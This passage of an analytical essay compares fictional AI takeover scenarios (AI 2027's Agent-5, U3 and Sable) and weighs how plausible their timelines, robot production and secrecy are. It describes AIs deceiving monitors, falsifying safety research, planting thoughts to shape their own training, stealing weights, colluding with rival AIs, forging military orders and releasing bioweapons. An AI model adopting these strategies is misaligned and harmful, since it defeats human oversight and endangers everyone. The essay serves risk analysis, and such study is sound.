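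The appendix suggests that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the conversations with senators, who were already inclined to agree. But a typical lobbyist could not build a false mind-reading tool that passes every test, or help design the system that monitors him. Even without superhuman charm, the plot depends on superhuman technical deception and on officials having no independent way to check what they are shown.

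In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes roughly this kind of independent check. He wants individuals to have their own "locally-running AI that is explicitly loyal to them", which could warn users when a more powerful system is manipulating them. The researcher Abram Demski summarised Buterin's critique as granting the plot until the AI tries to kill people. From there, Buterin disputes that biotechnology, hacking and persuasion would reliably let the AI succeed.

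Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He added that a small company might work it out in 2028, but by then Agent-5 can use regulation and distractions to obstruct it. Demski similarly argued that people would be relying on AI to build their defences while all the best AIs were working together against them. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, doubted that defences would arrive in time and asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

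Kokotajlo's objection is a little too sweeping. The AI Futures Project's notes describe Agent-2 as mostly aligned, though it tends to flatter users and repeat the company's positions. So OpenBrain does have a fairly loyal AI and uses it as a monitor, but Agent-2 is too weak to detect what Agent-5 is doing. Personal advisers would have to be loyal and nearly as capable as the system they were watching. Slower development would make this easier, because the trusted model would be closer in capability to the one it monitored.

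Tom Davidson, another participant, thought OpenBrain's staff could catch an AI that was holding back. They could ask it for the 50 most promising projects to defend humanity and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and OpenBrain could train the model not to do it again. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to go to this much trouble, but he was still more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

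Kokotajlo answered that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, OpenAI would quite possibly be doing none of them. Few would take this as proof of evil intent, because people disagree about what a responsible company should do. In the same way, some of OpenBrain's staff would conclude that Agent-5 was hostile but would be unable to convince enough of their colleagues.

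Lukas Finnveden replied that employees have much more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. He compared the employees to the US government and all of civil society acting together. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5. He had been imagining leaders who trust it and perhaps a few junior employees who don't.

So their disagreement is largely about who is suspicious. The scenario doesn't fully fit Kokotajlo's description here, because four of the ten committee members had just voted to stop using Agent-4. The story never returns to these four, and a month later the committee as a whole is delighted with Agent-5. Some of them might well have changed their minds after seeing excellent test results, but a minority that large could also have demanded that outsiders run the tests. The plot requires Agent-5 to win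 over or outvote these members, which is harder than reassuring the six who already agreed with it.

### The coup that Agent-5 forgoes

In December 2027, Agent-5 could "plausibly launch an overt coup right now", using the general disruption to create a pretext. It decides not to, because humans could probably still shut it down. It mostly follows the rules and gains influence through existing institutions, but occasionally commits a crime, such as blackmailing a stubborn official, when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

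The AI Futures Project explains this patience in a footnote. Agent-5 eventually wants the resources of space, and starting a few years later would put only a tiny fraction of them out of reach. It could lose everything in a failed coup, since humans still have greater physical power, including nuclear weapons. It therefore cares much more about reliability than about speed.

AI 2027 calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. It doesn't derive the date from a calculation, and a note on the October decision compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But the scenario clearly places the loss of humans' last real chance before Agent-5's public release in 2028 and before factories turn out robots in large numbers.

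At this point, Agent-5 has won over a company, the Oversight Committee and the top of the American government. Most businesses and soldiers have never used it, though some use simpler products that it designed. The early part of the takeover therefore needs perhaps a few hundred adopters, but they have to adopt new models extremely fast. Agent-4 appears in September, Agent-5 goes into internal use in November, and senior officials rely on it in December. If a department took a year to evaluate a new adviser, it would still be evaluating Agent-4 after the last chance to stop the takeover had passed.

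The officials matter because they could order a shutdown. If they kept their distance from Agent-5, it would still control much of OpenBrain and have the committee's permission to work on weapons and cyberattacks, but it would have less influence over anyone who might want to turn it off. It could attempt the risky coup or wait. Its preference for reliability suggests that it would wait, and since it is willing to give up years, a few more months of procurement would hardly matter.

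But waiting is also risky for Agent-5, because researchers might learn to read its thoughts. In the discussion of Vitalik's essay, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that hiding the method for evaluating alignment could significantly constrain AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, though a superintelligence could probably manage it. Another American company or DeepCent might also build a rival that does not share Agent-5's aims.

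Agent-4 took a similar risk by staying in the data centre and relying on its successor, Agent-5. *AI 2027 Response* questions why Agent-4 would trust Agent-5, and the AI Futures Project itself lists the difficulty of aligning a successor among the reasons a misaligned AI might try to escape. An AI that expects OpenBrain to replace it with something it cannot control has little reason to wait. Agent-5 has already worked out how to make the next model loyal to itself, so it can let the humans take their time. It also has reason to wait, because it still depends on them for physical work and they still have the nuclear weapons.

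## AI 2027: the military build-up and the robot economy

At the start of 2028 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 advises almost everyone who could order a shutdown. But people still make its chips, run its power stations and fix whatever breaks. Over the next two and a half years, it acquires weapons, factories and finally robots that can do this work without people.

### Release to the public and to the armed forces

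By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so its copies have had the equivalent of roughly a century of human thinking time since December. It runs OpenBrain's computers with almost no supervision. Major decisions still need human approval, but the people in charge nearly always accept its recommendations.

OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The AI Futures Project adds in a note that this safety case is correct, so a terrorist who asked Agent-5 for a biological weapon would be refused. But the case covers only how Agent-5 responds to other people's requests, and the danger in the story comes from Agent-5 pursuing its own goals.

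Many people lose their jobs, but tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians who take Agent-5's advice are generous to the unemployed. People who had warned about AI are ridiculed. When they object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, others reply that nothing bad has happened so far.

The AI Futures Project doesn't assume that a superintelligent adviser can make every agency fast. In its scenario, new medicines arrive every week but pass through the US Food and Drug Administration at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". Adoption is quickest where somebody senior can set aside the usual procedure, which military commanders can do more easily than drug regulators.

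Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, missiles and interceptors and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons within a few months that can withstand these threats. The commanders then take humans out of the loop and rush Agent-5 into the armed forces and the arms industry. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

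Early in 2028, the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each government relies on its own AI to judge how dangerous the other side is, and both AIs want an arms race. Once both countries start building weapons, the AIs' warnings become true.

The weapons listed by the AI Futures Project include a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, and small attack drones that a few spies could smuggle close to bases and data centres. But much of the list is Agent-5 itself, used for intelligence, espionage and command. Commanders see it beat every other strategist in war games and simulations. An army could start taking its advice within weeks, much as the politicians did, but the undersea drones would have to be built first. The story's schedule of a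 few months is therefore much easier to believe for Agent-5's role in command than for the undersea drones.

Deception by an AI is only one reason the commanders hurry. In the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain's AI is trustworthy, the Pentagon still gets first priority for new robots, and the arms race still leads both countries to trust their AIs with more and more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Kokotajlo said that AI companies' plan is to build superintelligence before China does and then "beat China". He said they rarely explain in public what this would involve, and that *AI 2027* depicts what it might look like.

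### Building where the rules don't apply

To arm faster, both governments open special economic zones with AI as the central planner. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay and a share in the companies. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them how to build each part of a factory, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. Some of the factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

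The governments in AI 2027 stop requiring permits in certain places, which takes one political decision instead of thousands of administrative ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a reason to expect such decisions. If one American state bans the robots, the factories go to the state next door, which collects the profits, and the same applies between countries. Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks some government will always allow it.

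### The treaty of 2029 and the attack of 2030

In AI 2027, America and China have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers by 2029, and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. They also have new nuclear missiles and new interceptors. After a long debate in which AIs assist both sides, the two governments agree to stop the build-up. Each will replace its AI with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart design it together, and international monitors watch as America replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5.

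The AI Futures Project explains in an appendix why two hostile governments might accept this. If one of them cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as everything the other country has. The governments therefore don't need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the designers. An inspector can confirm that a data centre runs Consensus-1, but not what goals the system has, and the AIs have built it to serve their own. The appendix presents the method as one that would work once somebody has solved alignment, which nobody has done in the race ending.

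The existing zones are overcrowded by late 2029, so governments around the world open new ones. They readily agree to this because the early investors are now trillionaires. Most people live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of a job. They know that the robots could overpower them, but they grow more confident with every week that passes without an attack. Consensus-1 waits much longer than a human plotter would, because its chances of success improve as it gathers power.

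Even in 2030, the AI gets permission before it builds in areas that people still control. For about three months, it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread unnoticed until nearly everyone carries them, and then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

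### How to get to a million robots a month

The slowdown ending gives more detail on how the robot factories get started. American factories build about a million cars a month. The AI Futures Project supposes that OpenBrain buys 10 per cent of those factories and converts them to make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, one for each car they used to build. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can pay with a fraction of a per cent of its shares. It begins in February 2028, and output is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. That total includes humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and many of these machines stay in one place on a factory floor.

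The precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The AI Futures Project assumes that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster by guiding every worker through every step and tracking every supplier's deliveries. It calls this a reasonable guess but very uncertain. It also cites, with "a massive grain of salt", a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time.

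After the conversion, robots help to build factories that make more robots. The AI Futures Project thinks a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year. Its main evidence is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons, so the factory probably weighs well under a million.

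This comparison understates the doubling time, because Tesla also needs steelworks, battery plants, mines and power stations, which would all have to double too. According to the appendix, the true figure could also be much shorter than a year, since plants and insects can double in weeks. In the story, growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude over a few years, which would cut the world economy's doubling time from about twenty years to seven or eight months.

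In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, robot production rises from 100,000 a month to a million a month in four or five months. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings. If output doubled every year, a build-up starting in February 2028 would take about 3.3 years and reach a million a month in mid-2031. If output doubled every five years, the build-up would take about 17 years and finish in the mid-2040s.

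Robots that build robots therefore can't explain the pace of growth in 2028. Wartime mobilisation comes closer to explaining it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that after the United States mobilised, its fighter plane output multiplied by 2.8 each year and its tank output by about 4.5.

| Growth in output | Time needed for a tenfold rise |
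|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | About 17 years |
| Doubles every year | About 3.3 years |
| American fighter planes in the Second World War | About 2.2 years |
| American tanks in the Second World War | About 1.5 years |
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | 4 to 5 months |

Dividing the two wartime figures by five gives roughly four to five months. The schedule is therefore about what the best industrial mobilisation on record would imply if superintelligent managers were five times better, which is a guess. If they are only twice as good, production reaches a million robots a month around the end of 2028 or in early 2029.

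Converted car factories could produce the whole million robots without any help from robots, but at one robot for each car, this would take every car factory in the United States. Those factories can be converted only once, so the next tenfold rise needs new buildings and machines. The AI Futures Project also expects the robot economy to double in less than a year at first because it can buy materials from the human economy and take over its equipment. Later it becomes too big to rely on these and has to dig its own mines and generate its own power.

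### Could factories move this fast?

Whether a million robots a month is a lot depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 the world made 16 million drones, which is more than a million a month, 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners, and about 570,000 robotic arms. They estimate that it made only about 16,000 humanoids, the type closest to a general replacement for a factory worker. A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate.

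Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would pass a million a month around 2030. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. They instead consider what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. If the robots in *AI 2027* were all humanoids, the scenario would exceed the plausible range for 2030 two years early.

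Most of the delay comes from factories. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric cars. A new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. Workers have to put up the building, then install and test precision machines, some of which come from suppliers with backlogs.

Some parts are also scarce. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, or 42,000 a month. OpenBrain's first 100,000 robots a month, if they were humanoids, would need more than twice that supply. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030. But in one of their wartime cases, the United States needed four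 years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government funding.

These estimates assume human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so they show what an ordinary industrial boom could do. A superintelligence might do better by designing a robot that needs fewer precision gears, but it would still have to wait for machine tools to be delivered, even if it knew exactly where they were.

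Engineers have doubts about the robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that a factory running at 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many industrial customers therefore expect 99.99 per cent. Agility, which makes humanoids, has reached this level in some applications but not in general-purpose work. Humanoids must also meet the existing safety rules for industrial machines. A special economic zone could waive those rules, but that would not make the robots more reliable.

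Some forecasters think *AI 2027* is too slow. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes it falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles. Going from his figure of 10,000 robots a year to the million a month in *AI 2027* takes about ten doublings, which would cut the price to roughly $10,000. His estimates in *Once robots can do physical jobs* suggest that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo guessed that the world would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, more than 80 times the rate in his own scenario.

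Economists have said surprisingly little about how fast factories would grow if AI could do all human work. According to Binder, most of them avoid the question by denying that AI will become so capable. He mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Because that estimate in effect held AI at its 2023 level for the whole decade, it can't be used to answer the question.

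Binder tries to answer this with the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He assumes that machines do all the work. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could staff those factories, the economy could reinvest nearly everything, and physical output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time somewhat, but it would stay well under two years. Because the tables include the steelworks and power stations, they are much better evidence for a one-year doubling time than the weight of a car factory.

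He also responds to three common objections. His calculation uses 2017 production methods, so it doesn't depend on new ideas, which may be getting harder to find. Services that people insist on getting from other people will become relatively expensive, but factories can still multiply. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This last answer is a little too simple, because the remaining task might be repairing chip-making machines, which most of the freed workers couldn't do.

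But for the first few years, Binder expects much slower growth than *AI 2027* depicts. Total production takes several years to double, because the economy starts with few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Robot output rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Investors also bid up the price of machinery and the wages of construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive at first. This fits badly with the contented public that *AI 2027* describes in 2028, since people might well blame the zones for higher prices. Binder leaves superintelligence out of his model, which the AI Futures Project would say is why his first years are slow.

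On these estimates, production is more likely to reach a million capable robots a month around 2030 or 2031 than in 2028, if AI good enough to control them exists by the end of 2027. Reaching that rate earlier depends almost entirely on how much time superintelligent management can save.

### Why the AI needs robots at all

Agent-5 needs robots to keep itself running after the 2030 attack. If it had killed everyone in 2028, the power stations would soon have stopped, and nobody would have replaced its chips as they failed. The attack itself doesn't need millions of robots, because a few laboratories could make a dozen pathogens. According to Rodriguez's summary, Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence would pour resources into robotics because it would be limited by its inability to act directly on the physical world.

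In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when this limit will disappear. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing after every human had died, which would require it to run and repair its own mines, chip factories and power stations. She thinks an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct, and that AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. In *AI 2027*, the machines are self-sufficient by the middle of 2030, which is early even by Cotra's estimate.

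Lee has learned from reporting on robots that they take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well but still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits are part of the reason. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable copies. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by poor AI, in which case better AI would make existing bodies much more useful.

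They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn by trial and error. Her view is more plausible in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 spends 2028 instructing factory workers through phones and glasses and could learn a lot from watching them.

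An AI might also manage without humanoids. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The appendix to *AI 2027* includes a similar idea, an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and feeds floating factories. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop.

An AI that is not yet self-sufficient can use people to do physical work. Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. In *AI 2027*, workers accept nearly the same arrangement in 2028 because the pay is excellent and they don't know Agent-5's goals. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. She warns that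 if it came to need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

Agent-5 therefore needs robots before it can get rid of people, but it can control people without them. As long as the government trusts Agent-5, people will keep its power stations running. The scenario's last plausible chance to stop it passes in December 2027, before the zones exist.

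## U3 and Sable: two scenarios in which the AI acts mainly in secret

Agent-5 can wait because officials trust it and its only serious rival, DeepCent-2, cooperates with it. An AI in a weaker position would have to use theft or deception to get what Agent-5 gets with permission: computers, influence over armies, and people to do physical work. The idea that an AI could do this is much older than *AI 2027*. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* calls it the "standard" argument and takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that hacks software across the world, manipulates people and quickly makes a fortune. Two scenarios from 2025 turn this argument into a detailed story.

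### U3 can't wait for governments

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) tells the story of U3, an AI that a fictional American company called OpenEye trains during 2025. Clymer is a technical safety researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the story. He calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and doesn't expect AI to progress as fast as it does there.

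U3 first takes over OpenEye's research. By October 2025 it writes almost all of the company's code. By December it runs most experiments without a human requesting them, and employees skim at most 1 per cent of them. U3 starts out equivalent to a top researcher sped up 10 times, reaches 100 times within a couple of months, and eventually levels off at around 1,000 times. It also guards the company's secrets by reading every log and code change and watching the security cameras.

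Some staff suspect that U3 is hiding its real goals, because earlier versions faked results. But it thinks in strings of numbers that people can't read, as Agent-4 does, and OpenEye's lie detectors find nothing wrong. Two American competitors are four months behind and another rival, Deepsqueek, is seven, so nobody has much time to investigate.

In March 2026, U3 secretly takes control of the computers in OpenEye's data centres. It then falsifies the safety researchers' results, making their best methods for reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and their worst ones look like breakthroughs. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean the machines, a delay OpenEye is unlikely to accept with competitors so close. U3 has also planted evidence that blames an outside hacker in case someone notices.

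U3 then passes a compressed copy of itself to an Israeli informant inside the company. Within months, copies are running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres. One copy gets onto the internet from a Russian server and earns money from remote jobs, trading and fraud. It gradually collects computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, spread over hidden sites around the world.

The governments in this story are fairly cautious. From February 2026, an American executive order bans companies from building AI that competes with humans unless they have proper safeguards. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests the companies' security, and government employees help oversee training. Washington and Beijing agree not to deploy anything much more capable than Nova, OpenEye's commercial model, except for military and some small research uses. OpenEye has a defence arm that works with about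 thirty small teams in government agencies and contractors, but U3 has no general role in the armed forces.

Clymer writes that U3 "cannot wait for heads of state to deploy U3 into their militaries", because other companies' AIs are becoming stronger and more numerous. One of them, Claudius, has already accused U3 of being misaligned, but officials ignored the warning because Claudius's developer would benefit if OpenEye slowed down. U3 therefore chooses a more violent route than it would have liked. Institutions' slowness doesn't protect anyone in this scenario, because it is one of U3's reasons for attacking.

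U3 sets up biotechnology companies with real directors and employees. The employees think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but over about four months they help U3 develop several pathogens. Some are mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of life's normal molecules. People and animals have no immunity to these organisms.

Meanwhile, U3 feeds forged intelligence to both superpowers. The CIA comes to believe that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and Chinese leaders hear that America plans to strike their AI industry. In July 2026, U3 imitates an American commander's voice and orders a ship near Taiwan to fire on a Chinese base. The president is surprised, but he goes along with the war rather than admit a mistake. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles.

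U3 then releases the pathogens, and people fall ill in 30 major cities. Clymer dates the outbreak to June, before the war it is supposed to follow, so the months are only approximate. U3 offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, while America and China ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities.

U3 fights back from hidden industrial bases on every major continent. Its workers come from criminal groups and cults, and U3 has vaccinated them in advance or sent them protective suits. By January 2027, only 3 per cent of the world's population is alive. In 2031, robots begin to outnumber human workers and U3 no longer needs people, but it has a "grain of morality" left and keeps the survivors in glass domes.

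The most important adopters in this story are OpenEye's own staff, who hand U3 their research and much of their security within a few months. The next most important are the foreign intelligence services that steal U3 and learn to trust it. Clymer says that humanity has "already lost" in early 2026, once U3 controls OpenEye's data centres and has copies elsewhere. At that point the war has not started and no army depends on U3.

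Military use of U3 hardly affects the plot, but U3 would have had far less chance to improve itself or seize the data centres if OpenEye had not let it run research and security. The public's use of Nova also helps U3, because by then it is no longer unusual for workers to wear headsets and take orders from an AI through earbuds, as they do in U3's laboratories. In a country that had adopted commercial AI more slowly, somebody might have asked questions about the laboratories.

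### Sable creates the demand for itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they spend the middle third of the book on an example story about an AI called Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they say the story "isn't a prediction".

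A company called Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, reports that in the book Sable produces over a trillion strings of numbers during this run. If each string were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

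Sable spends only part of this effort on mathematics. According to SuperSummary's chapter summaries of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its way of thinking changes so much within an hour that Galvanic's monitors can no longer reliably recognise thoughts about escape. Sable isn't connected to the internet, but it knows that Galvanic will use its answers to train it further. It repeats certain thoughts while working on the problems so that training will build them into every later version. It also avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because that would attract too much attention.

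The engineers are pleased, and a few days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies inside those companies begin to work together. They steal Sable's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. They also break into Galvanic and replace Sable-mini, the model Galvanic is about to release to the public, with a version that serves Sable. Over the next five months, Sable earns money, befriends lonely people, gains access to biological laboratories and sabotages rival AI companies. It can't reach some military AI laboratories because their networks have no outside connection.

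Sable still needs people. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable doesn't kill everyone at this stage because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It also doesn't turn itself into a superintelligence, because it isn't sure the result would share its goals and needs more computing power to solve that problem.

Sable therefore designs a virus and gets a human researcher to release it. The infection feels like a mild cold but gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Sable-mini can design a personal cure in about an hour, so people give it every suitable chip in the world. Six months after the outbreak, 10 per cent of humanity is dead and so few workers remain that nobody resists automation any more. A year later the cancers return, and factories begin to make humanoid robots to replace the dead.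 About three years after its test run, Sable understands its own thinking well enough to improve itself safely. It becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

In this story, AI adoption both helps Sable take over and results from Sable's actions. Sable escapes through Galvanic's corporate customers within days, and the public release of Sable-mini lets it study and influence almost everyone. Sable then causes much wider adoption by creating an emergency that only AI seems able to solve. It needs this adoption because the extra chips let it solve its last technical problem and the robots can eventually replace human workers.

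The virus removes the usual reasons for institutions to move slowly. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, society can only just stay ahead of the mutating virus by deploying AI as fast as possible. If a health ministry insisted on a year of tests, its patients would die. Aschenbrenner argued that frightened governments move quickly, and Sable's virus frightens them. But the emergency speeds up decisions much more than construction. Data centres can start running Sable-mini within days, while in the book the robot factories open about a year and a half after the outbreak.

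In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return earlier than any of this. They say it is, in a sense, the moment when Galvanic keeps going despite the warning signs, and that it is too late once Sable escapes.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* argues that Sable doesn't need the customers either. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped straight to superintelligence with Galvanic as the only adopter. The piece says the slower version was chosen partly because readers would find it easier to believe.

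### Substitutes for official roles

No government gives U3 or Sable command of an army or regular access to its leaders. Each finds another way to get most of what officials and company managers give Agent-5.

| What people give Agent-5 | How U3 gets it | How Sable gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hacks OpenEye's data centres and buys chips secretly | Obtains 2,000 chips, then gets the rest during the epidemic |
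| Influence over armed forces | Forges intelligence and fakes an order | Does without it |
| Factories and workers | Builds hidden bases and recruits people to run them | Lets people build robots to replace the dead |
| Protection against a shutdown | Hides copies in several countries | Hides a copy and makes patients depend on its cures |

These substitutes demand more of an AI than official roles do. In its official roles, Agent-5 has to lobby competently and deceive its monitors. U3 has to succeed at hacking, espionage, biology and war within about five months, and any of these could expose it. Sable attempts less at once but has to stay hidden for about three years. An AI capable enough to take over through trusted roles might therefore still fail if it had to work in secret.

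In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers Sable's route to power through hacking and disease unnecessary. He prefers the plot of *AI 2027*, where people gradually give the AI control of the economy "because it makes economic sense". He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way because they are still answering critics from 2005 who believed nobody would be foolish enough to hand over such control, an objection Alexander dismisses.

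Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends the book in his *Book Review*. Like Alexander, he expects people to hand over almost everything without a crisis. But many readers don't expect this, and he says the plot makes Sable's task as hard as possible to show that it would win anyway. This defence only works if Sable's difficult steps are believable. Alexander's confidence in a voluntary handover doesn't make them more believable, because people could be very willing to give an AI power and still be able to catch one that tried to steal it.

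### Could the AI stay hidden?

Mowshowitz names three hard steps in the story. Sable's copies have to cooperate, Sable has to get well ahead of other AIs, and people must not work out what is happening in time to organise a response. He expects plenty of people would suspect something, but that this wouldn't change the outcome much. His example is leaded petrol, which countries kept using for a long time despite clear warnings because nobody had definitive proof of harm.

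Leaded petrol is a good comparison for the months when Sable quietly earns money and makes friends. It fits U3 less well, because a war and an epidemic make people look for a culprit. A reader of Clymer's story objected that an unexplained deadly pathogen would make people suspect AI and that an angry public would destroy it. The reader also thought people couldn't build a biological weapon without knowing it. Even in the story, officials are suspicious enough of how the war began that it doesn't become nuclear. Analysts later search satellite images for U3's bases, but they are too late, only because the pathogens are already spreading.

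Clymer anticipates such objections and interrupts the story halfway through to say that his guesses are "probably wildly off" and that he has not studied biology seriously since high school. He asks readers who think the experiments would take too long, or that governments would react differently, to remember that a blogger wrote the plan and a superintelligence would have a better one. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a good enough plan exists. Even a superintelligence has to wait for cells to grow, and Clymer himself says U3's biggest bottleneck is the days that experiments take.

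Clymer's choice of mirror life as the weapon makes one common defence less convincing. Vitalik Buterin argues that by 2030 people might wear devices that protect them from almost any infection, but he says his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life. In 2024, researchers thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away. U3 develops it in about four months, mostly by replacing many laboratory tests with computer simulations. If the simulations were less accurate than Clymer assumes, U3 would have to run its laboratories for longer and risk discovery.

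In both stories, as in *AI 2027*, the AI's secrecy also depends on its having thoughts that people can't read. Mowshowitz accepts that the plot may need this. When he reviewed the book, AI models still reasoned mostly in human language, but he doubted that this would remain the most efficient method.

AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, removed this assumption from its retelling. Its Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, which the channel says is meant to show that the story might not need a major breakthrough in AI design. But Galvanic could then read any escape plan that Sable wrote during the test.

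The background page for the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists experiments in which models schemed, resisted being shut down or appeared to realise that they were in a test. These experiments are good reason to expect that an AI might try to deceive its developers, but much weaker evidence that thousands of copies could keep a secret for years on computers belonging to many different companies.

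Getting well ahead of other AIs is difficult too. Sable manages it because it becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten that this invented technique conveniently lets one AI become dangerous overnight, whereas he expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over years. Mowshowitz replies that similar techniques had already started to appear, such as Google DeepMind's Deep Think. U3 has strong rivals, some of which defend their data centres so well that it decides not to attack those centres. These rivals make U3's position less secure and are the reason it attacks so soon.

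### Who does the physical work?

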